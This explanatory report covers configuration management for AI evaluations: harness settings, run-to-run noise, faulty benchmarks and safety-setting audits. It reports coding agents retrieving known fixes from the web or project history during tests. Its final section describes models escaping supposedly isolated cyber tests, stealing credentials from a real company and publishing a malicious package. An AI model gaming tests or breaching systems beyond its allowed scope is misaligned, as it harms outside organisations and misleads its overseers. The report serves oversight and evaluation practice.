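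The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the success rate was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. The effect went in the same direction on the company's other models, but it has not rigorously tested other developers' models. It also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the API is slower at busy times, but did not measure this. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

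### Setting the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit

Container software reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for each container and stops the container if its memory use reaches a kill limit. If the two are set to the same amount, a momentary spike can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. With no kill limit, an agent can use whatever memory is free, so its score may depend on what else the machine is running. A kill limit somewhat above the guarantee leaves room for spikes and still holds every agent to the same maximum.

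Anthropic recommends setting the gap between a task's guaranteed resources and its kill limit so that scores at the two levels are within noise of each other. To find that gap, a team can run the test with both settings at the recommended amount, then raise only the kill limit to two, three and five times that amount. The team should pick a limit that removes most of the infrastructure errors without clearly raising the score. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic considered three times the recommended amount a reasonable compromise because it removed about two thirds of these errors.

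"Within noise" is a weak criterion on its own, because a team that does fewer runs gets noisier averages and can dismiss a larger difference. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a rise would matter. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of 1.5√(2/n). With 18 runs at each setting, that is 0.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1 point either way. An observed rise of less than 1 point then makes a true rise of more than 2 points unlikely.

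Any memory above the guaranteed amount comes from whatever memory the machine isn't using, so the team should calibrate on machines that are as busy as they will be during ordinary tests. The team should also recalibrate when a new model tends to use much more memory than the last one.

### How much identical runs differ

Scores also vary when nothing in the manifest changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, in effect an A/A test of each combination.

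Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median standard deviation, two single runs have to differ by more than 4.2 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.5) for the difference to be significant, and many published improvements are smaller than that.

The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to fix a bug in the web framework Django and wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning in two runs at temperature zero. It then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

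Setting the temperature to zero, which a team might do to make results reproducible, did not reduce the variation for any combination of model and scaffold, and it could make the agent worse. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero.

Older results looked more reassuring because the average score was steady, but the set of solved tasks still changed between runs. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of a GPT-4 agent on a smaller version of SWE-bench, with scores between 17.33% and 18.67%, and describes the variance in average performance as relatively low. Yet the agent solved 32.67% of the tasks in at least one run. A steady average is therefore of little use to a team that relies on particular tasks as regression tests.

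The number of runs also affects what a score means. With its training scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% on all five. The last figure matters most to the insurance firm, whose policyholders expect a correct answer every time. An 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference between two agents' average scores requires about 9 full runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference requires about 36.

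### Answers that agents can find during a test

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent with access to the web or a project's history may be able to look up the solution. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a test of this at Cursor, a coding tool company. A model audited 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, without access to the pass or fail results. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's stored history in 9%.

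Jain then used a stricter harness that deletes a project's history before the agent starts and restores it only for grading. It also blocks network access except to approved package sites.

| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Standard harness | Sealed harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models.

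The 63% figure corresponds to about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87.1 points, but sealing the repositories lowered the score by only 14.1. Opus could apparently solve most of those bugs without looking up the answer. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Jain adds that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that telling the model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer.

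Cursor has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Composer 2.5 and the article recommends private benchmarks such as the company's own CursorBench. But Composer lost more points than any other model on SWE-bench Pro, a result the company would not have wanted to invent. The direction of the effect seems credible, but an outside team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact figures.

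Part of the problem was poor upkeep. SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed future history from their container images, but Cursor was using older copies. Another image included a version of jq, a data-processing program, that was newer than the bug the agent was supposed to fix. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, concluded that someone had already fixed it, and went looking for the solution.

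### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

Locking down a harness can also make a model look less capable than it is. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the official tests and gives every model the same simple harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly.

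OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old messages instead of dropping them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect itself.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's next flagship model on two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the developer's features for managing context, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

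| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

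The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

Smaller differences in the table are harder to interpret because ARC Prize's testing policy bases each score on a single run. Nobody can tell from one run whether Astra does worse at low effort than at none, or whether 99.9% is better than 98.6%. The policy is otherwise a good model of record-keeping. ARC Prize publishes a configuration file for every model, keeps tools off unless that file declares them, and posts replays of the games.

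People soon mix up scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that same harness Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. TNW also reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement after publishing it. One correction raised Sol's ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5%, because OpenAI had used a level of reasoning that customers can't buy. A published score should therefore include the harness version, and any correction should include a date and a reason.

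### When to standardise the harness

A standard harness is useful for comparing models or tracking one product over time because it rules out the harness as the cause of a difference in scores. It also prevents developers from building the solution into the harness. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-made harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the harness's designers had supplied a strategy that did not transfer.

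François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has proposed a sensible rule for which harnesses to allow in benchmark tests. As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would exclude harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He would allow general API settings that any customer can use, if the tester reports the settings and the cost. He accepts that this makes comparisons between developers less equal.

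But using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the gap between models can depend on the scaffold. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, a large coding model called Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with a minimal scaffold, and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. With the scaffold used to train DeepSWE-preview, Devstral-2 solved 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4%. Evaluators comparing models should ideally use at least two scaffolds and report the results for each.

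A standard harness is most misleading when the goal is to measure the most a model can do. If the harness leaves out features the model was trained with, a low score is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability. This matters especially for tests of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker could use a better harness. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, but using leading products, such as Claude Code, to find the limits of what models can do.

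The insurance firm should test with the scaffold and settings that its customers get, and keep them fixed between comparisons. When the product's scaffold changes, the firm should run the evaluation once with each version so that it can connect the old scores to the new ones.

### The upkeep routine

Maintaining the harness starts with an A/A test, which repeats the evaluation about ten times on an unchanged system. Runs made one after another share the same server load, so the team should spread them over several days and times of day. The standard deviation of the scores shows how large a later difference has to be to stand out from normal variation between runs. With only ten runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. The team should repeat the test whenever the harness moves to different machines.

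An A/A test measures noise, but it doesn't reveal whether scores have shifted since last year. To detect such a shift, the team needs an anchor model, a fixed model that it reruns on every version of the harness. An open-weight model on the team's own machines is the best choice, because no provider can update or retire it. The anchor should pass a moderate share of the tasks, since a model that passes nearly all of them has little room for its score to rise. If the anchor's and the product's scores drop by similar amounts after a harness update, the harness is the likely cause.

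One anchor model may not be enough. If Cursor had used only Opus 4.6 as its anchor, it would have concluded that sealing the repositories hardly mattered, even though doing so lowered Opus 4.8's score by 14.1 points. A team should add a recent, strong model as a second anchor. The team also shouldn't adjust the product's score by subtracting the change in the anchor's score, because a harness can affect the two models differently.

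The team can check the parser and grader without running any model under test. It stores complete transcripts from perhaps 100 past runs, along with any files the grader needs, and grades them again after every update. Because the transcripts don't change, any systematic change in the grades must come from the parser or grader. A grader that is an ordinary program should reproduce every grade exactly, but a grader model's results may vary by chance, so the team should have it grade each transcript several times.

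Stable grades can still be wrong, so a grader model also needs a set of answers that human experts have labelled. If p is the true share of correct answers, s is the share of correct answers that the grader passes and w is the share of wrong answers that it passes, the measured score is

m = ps + (1 − p)w

Suppose p is 70%, s is 95% and w is 10%. The measured score is 69.5%, which looks almost perfect because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If an update to the grader then raises w to 20%, the score rises to 72.5% although the product has not improved. Overall agreement with the experts would hide this weakness, so the team should measure s and w separately. It can then recover the true rate from

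p = (m − w)/(s − w)

If w is 10%, estimating it from 100 wrong answers in the labelled set gives a standard error of 3 points. That uncertainty alone shifts the corrected score by about 1 point, so the set should not be much smaller. Anthropic advises letting a grader model answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and using a separate grader for each quality that matters. The firm should pin the grader to a snapshot and, before the provider retires that snapshot, run the replacement on the same labelled answers.

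A team should count infrastructure crashes separately from ordinary failures. Suppose 330 of 500 tasks pass and 29 crash. The score is 66.0% if the team counts crashes as failures and 70.1% if it leaves them out. Neither figure is clearly right, because leaving crashes out assumes that the crashed tasks were as easy as the rest, and Anthropic found that most of its crashed runs would have failed anyway. Reporting the numbers of passes, failures and crashes lets readers see that the true score lies between 66.0% and 71.8%. Rerunning the crashed tasks is better, if the team sets the same maximum number of retries for every model and never retries an ordinary failure. The team also has to decide in advance whether exceeding the kill limit counts as a crash or a failure.

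Somebody also has to read transcripts. If a fault affects one run in ten, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one example. Reading failed runs can uncover a correct answer that the grader rejected or, when every model fails the same task, a fault in the task itself. Successful runs need reading too, because reading only the failures would miss faults that raise the score. In some internal tests, for example, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining project history left over from earlier attempts. Starting every attempt from a clean copy of the environment prevents this.

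## Correcting, re-versioning and retiring test sets

A harness can work perfectly and still produce wrong scores if the tasks are faulty. A test set is a fixed collection of tasks, each with an answer key or a program that checks the result, and the people who write these make mistakes. The mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of tasks reject every correct answer. These faulty tasks account for 7% of the failures of a model that solves 30% of the sound tasks, but just over half the failures of a model that solves 95% of them.

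### How a fixed test set loses accuracy

| Fault | Effect on scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key, or a test that rejects correct work | Usually too low | Correct it and grade the stored answers again |
| Test that accepts incomplete work | Too high | Write a stricter test and grade the stored answers again |
| Misleading or incomplete instructions | Usually too low | Rewrite them and run the models again |
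| Leakage into training data | Too high | New tasks |
| Scores near the maximum | Differences between models disappear | Harder tasks |

Leakage happens when a model's training data includes the test tasks or their solutions. Correcting a leaked task doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Some test authors put a canary string in their files, a unique piece of text that developers can use to find the files and exclude them from training, but this works only if developers search for the string.

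Which error is more dangerous depends on what the test is for. In a test of a dangerous capability, a score that is too low makes the model look safer than it is. In the insurance firm's accuracy test, a score that is too high is worse.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a corrected version of an older test, SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

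OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the sample, the tests required details that the instructions did not specify. One test imported a function named get_annotation, which the instructions did not mention, so a good solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions did not describe. For example, the programmers of a mathematics library had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three, but the instructions described only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

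OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If they were impossible and every other task were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so the faults could explain much of the slowdown near 80%. The sample would also tend to miss tasks whose tests accept incomplete work, because o3 would usually have passed them.

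OpenAI also found leakage. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the instructions did not clearly ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different developers, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such hints.

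OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### Why models can pass broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

Later that year OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. OpenAI then had two groups review the flagged tasks.

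In one review, AI agents several times inspected each task's code and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This agent pipeline found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. In the other, five experienced software engineers judged each task before seeing the pipeline's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

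The broken tasks, 30% of the total, do not all reject every solution, because one model scored 80.3%, more than the 70% available from sound tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, the other 10.3 points came from passing about a third of the broken ones. If it solved only 90% of the sound tasks, it passed 58% of the broken ones.

Some of these passes probably came from tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the set, about 69 tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. A model can also pass an unfair test by guessing the missing requirement, remembering the original fix or looking it up, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in Cursor's audit. Because faulty tests can raise or lower a score, leaving the broken tasks out of the total does not correct it. For example, dividing 80.3% by 0.7 would give an impossible score of 115%.

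The 30% could also be too low, because both groups reviewed the 286 flagged tasks but not the other 445. Checking a random sample of 60 unflagged tasks would have taken little extra work. If reviewers had found no faults in the sample, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unflagged tasks were broken.

Before OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, it checked the set for leakage and found much less than in SWE-bench Verified. But both sets take their tests from open-source projects, whose programmers wrote them to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. A replacement set needs an audit for every fault that led to the old set's retirement, preferably before anyone recommends it. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new tests specifically for AI models.

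### Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath

Test sets written by experts can also contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains with funding from OpenAI. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, most of which are private. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI added a notice to its page for the test, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, reporting that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch AI thus warned readers about the existing scores a month before the corrected ones were ready.

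On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version of the test set, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together, these make up 42% of the original 350 problems, more than the first review had flagged.

In Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, no model could have scored above 62% on the old version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75% on the new version, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% early in 2026, before the corrections. The changes affected only 38% of the problems, so they could explain part of the rise of almost 80 points, but not all of it.

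Scores on the repaired test were therefore close to the maximum almost immediately. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, and a score of 88% means Fable 5 solved 36 of them. No single run by a later model could be significantly better than Fable 5's. Even if the later model solved all 41, a paired comparison would give a p-value of 0.06, because it would need to solve at least six problems that Fable 5 failed for p to fall below 0.05.

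FrontierMath also has a guard against leakage. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, including five of the withheld problems. This result does not suggest that OpenAI's access gave it an unfair advantage, but eight problems are too few to rule one out.

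### METR's new task suite and modelling correction

Changing a test set can alter a trend as well as individual scores. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model should succeed half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its task suite, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. METR mostly updated or removed tasks because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or models could pass them by cheating. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest.

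| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The oldest models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so no single conversion factor could turn the old scores into the new ones, and the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

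METR had also moved to new evaluation software, so it had to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizons with either. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the changes.

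Readers can easily mistake a change in the calculation for faster progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about one of METR's updates, reported that the estimated doubling time had gone from seven months to about 3.5. But the longer figure covers models since 2019, while the shorter one covers only recent models. For models released since 2024, METR's old suite already gave a doubling time of 109 days, or about 3.6 months, and the new suite gives 89 days.

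A few weeks after changing the suite, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the chance p that a model succeeds at a task of length t, which can be written as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both from the model's results. Until 3 March its software also penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. For strong models, this pushed the 50% point too far out.

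If a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of h = 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the slope. The horizon is 10.1 hours if β is 0.60 and 11.4 hours if β is 0.57, so a slope that is 5% too shallow makes the horizon 13% too long. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

The estimates are still fragile for the strongest models because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours. That could be a sign of leakage, but METR found no evidence that the model had memorised the tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained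 on them. METR suspects that the horizon fell because the estimate depends heavily on a handful of tasks.

These uncertainties are larger than the correction. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new suite nearly saturated, and since May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### How to correct a test set

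The team should first log the error, with the task, the test set version, the evidence and the date. If many tasks may be faulty, the team should publish a warning at once, as Epoch AI did.

The people who correct a test set should not know which models' scores the correction will raise. They also need to review tasks that models passed as well as tasks they failed. Suppose the insurance firm's tool passes 463 of its 500 tasks, but 20 of the failures are right answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, and 20 of the passes are wrong answers that the tests accepted. Correcting only the failures would raise the score from 92.6% to 96.6%, while correcting both would leave it at 92.6%.

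The corrected set then needs a new version number, and so does any other change that could affect scores. In the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, for example, version 1.1.0 gave models ten times as many tokens, two later versions only updated the evaluation software, and version 1.1.4 corrected two problems.

Evaluators should also report how many tasks they ran. Epoch AI found that OpenAI had tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems. Like crashed runs, the missing tasks leave the score on the full set uncertain.

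Version 1.1.4 corrected one fault in the grader and another in a problem statement. Epoch AI could regrade the stored solutions after fixing the grader, but models had to try the corrected problem again. Epoch AI reran it only for models that had scored above 10%. This saved money, but a weaker model could not gain a point even if it would have solved the corrected problem. Choosing the models in advance, without regard to their scores, would avoid this small bias.

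The team also has to rerun its anchor models on every new version of the test set, because other old models may be unavailable. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of them. It had run two models on the new tasks before those models were retired, which is worth doing whenever a provider announces a retirement date.

Old and new scores should appear side by side, and the old version of the test set should stay available for checking. Epoch AI and METR both do this. A third score, for unchanged tasks only, would help separate the effect of corrections from that of new tasks. METR's figures imply that about 102 tasks stayed the same.

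Finally, someone has to revisit the decisions that relied on the old scores. OpenAI says that it uses test results in deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 10 hours. A correction that lowers an estimate from 12 hours to 9.6 would remove the requirement. But METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so it would be unwise to remove the safeguards because of that correction alone. If a correction moves a score from just below the limit to above it, the developer should promptly review the decisions that relied on that score. To find the affected decisions, the developer needs a record of the test version and score used for each one.

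### When to repair a test and when to retire it

Repair makes sense when the tasks are private, the faults are limited to particular tasks and the best models still have room to improve. It also preserves some continuity, since the unchanged tasks link the old scores to the new. Retirement is better when solutions have leaked, when too few sound tasks remain unsolved, or when the method of collecting tasks keeps producing faults. SWE-bench Verified had all three problems to some degree, and it had already been through one expensive repair.

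It is less clear whether FrontierMath was worth repairing. The repair did little to extend its useful life as a test of the best models, but it corrected the record of what they could do, which a developer needed for safety decisions. Removing the faulty problems without correcting them would have taken less work, but it could have changed the test's difficulty, because mistakes may be more common in the hardest problems.

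Leaving a known fault in a test set keeps new scores comparable with old ones. This is reasonable for a few weeks while a team prepares a new version, or when the fault affects every system about equally. It is a poor choice when a decision depends on the actual level of the score, or when the fault affects strong models more than weak ones, as METR's did. Publishing both the original and corrected series of scores preserves the comparison and keeps the error out of the current score.

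A replacement test can also be too hard. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved mathematics problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and four other models solved none, so the test cannot yet rank those four. Models have to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. There is therefore no answer key to get wrong, but a person or program still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly. Once somebody publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training.

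A team should introduce a replacement test while scores on the old one still have room to improve, and run both for a time. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so waiting until the old test is saturated may leave no period in which both are informative.

If the insurance firm pins its model, it can keep the old test set for regression testing, as long as nobody uses the scores to judge how capable the model is. Leaked answers affect this month's score about as much as last month's, so a sudden drop still suggests that something in the serving configuration has changed.

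## Checking that safety settings match the records

A configuration audit, the last of the four functions of configuration management, compares the recorded settings with those of the running system. Safety settings especially need auditing, because a wrong one often has no effect that users would notice or that would show up in test scores. In the summer of 2026, three AI developers learned that test environments they believed were cut off from the internet had been connected to it, and that their models had used the connection to break into real organisations' systems.

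### How to run a configuration audit

The auditor checks each declared value against the running system rather than rereading the configuration file, which records only what someone meant to set. The best evidence usually comes from attempting something the setting should prevent. For example, if the insurance firm's manifest lists its claims lookup as read-only, the auditor tries to change a dummy claim and expects an error.

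| Setting | Sample record | How to observe the real value |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | No connections except to the model's API | Try to reach an outside server from every machine in the environment |
| Safeguards | Input classifier off for one test, on everywhere else | Send a planted test case along every route |
| Logging | Every tool call, kept for 12 months | Make a marked call and find it in the log, then check the date of the oldest entry |
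| Credentials | One key, read-only, expires 30 November | Try a forbidden action with the key, and look for working keys that aren't in the records |
| Data sent to graders | Final answers only | Put a unique marker in the model's private reasoning and search the grader's input for it |

Credentials and public endpoints also need checking. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried but failed to get internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. Comparing each key's spending with its recorded purpose could reveal a stolen key, and regularly scanning an organisation's own addresses from outside could reveal an exposed endpoint.

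The last row of the table matters because a grader that sees a model's private reasoning can end up shaping it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that a fraction of the company's training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. The company traced the problem to several misconfigurations, and in April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks and misconfiguration, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before reuse. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for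 longer.

### Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six in which it had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest from April.

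All six runs took place in environments belonging to Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic had left off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, to measure what the models could do without them. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.

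In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. In the third, an internal research model compromised one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

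Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. By the time of its announcement, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

### What each company believed

Anthropic believed the environments had no internet access and wrote its prompts accordingly. It blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and adds that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until the July review. Its post does not explain what each side had understood. Irregular agrees in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available". According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular normally checks that a fictional target doesn't share a real company's name, but failed to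 do so here.

Irregular also argues, reasonably, that realistic tests sometimes require controlled internet access. A customer therefore can't assume that every test has the same access setting. Both companies need to agree on the setting for each test and record it in writing.

As far as the public accounts show, Anthropic and Irregular believed the same thing, and the prompt matched it. Comparing the two companies' documents would therefore probably have found nothing wrong, so somebody had to try the connection to find the problem.

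Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In the spring it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But this effort missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

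A small random sample of runs was unlikely to reveal the incidents. If six runs in 141,006 contain an incident, a random 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to review about 39% of the runs, or 55,000. The open connection was probably present in far more than six runs, so it would have been much easier to find than the incidents.

The fault also affected other customers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta confirmed that its evaluator had made a configuration error, but did not confirm a claim that its model had altered the other company's systems. This was a systematic failure in the sense of IEC 61508, so running more tests with the same supplier repeated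 it. A connection test by any one of the three customers might have protected the other two.

### What Anthropic had changed by 31 August

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It then added a classifier that monitors each test as it runs. If a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation.

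A scan of Anthropic's recent internal evaluations found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Misconfigured environments were not unique to Irregular, however, because the scan also found various misconfigurations that models had made use of. None of these had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several practices. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside it. Before every evaluation, the organisation must verify this and confirm that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. The organisation must also run a live monitor that is given the scope of the exercise and can end it.

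The practices also change the wording of partners' prompts from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet". The new instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes the old statement false.

### Why misconfiguration was not the whole cause

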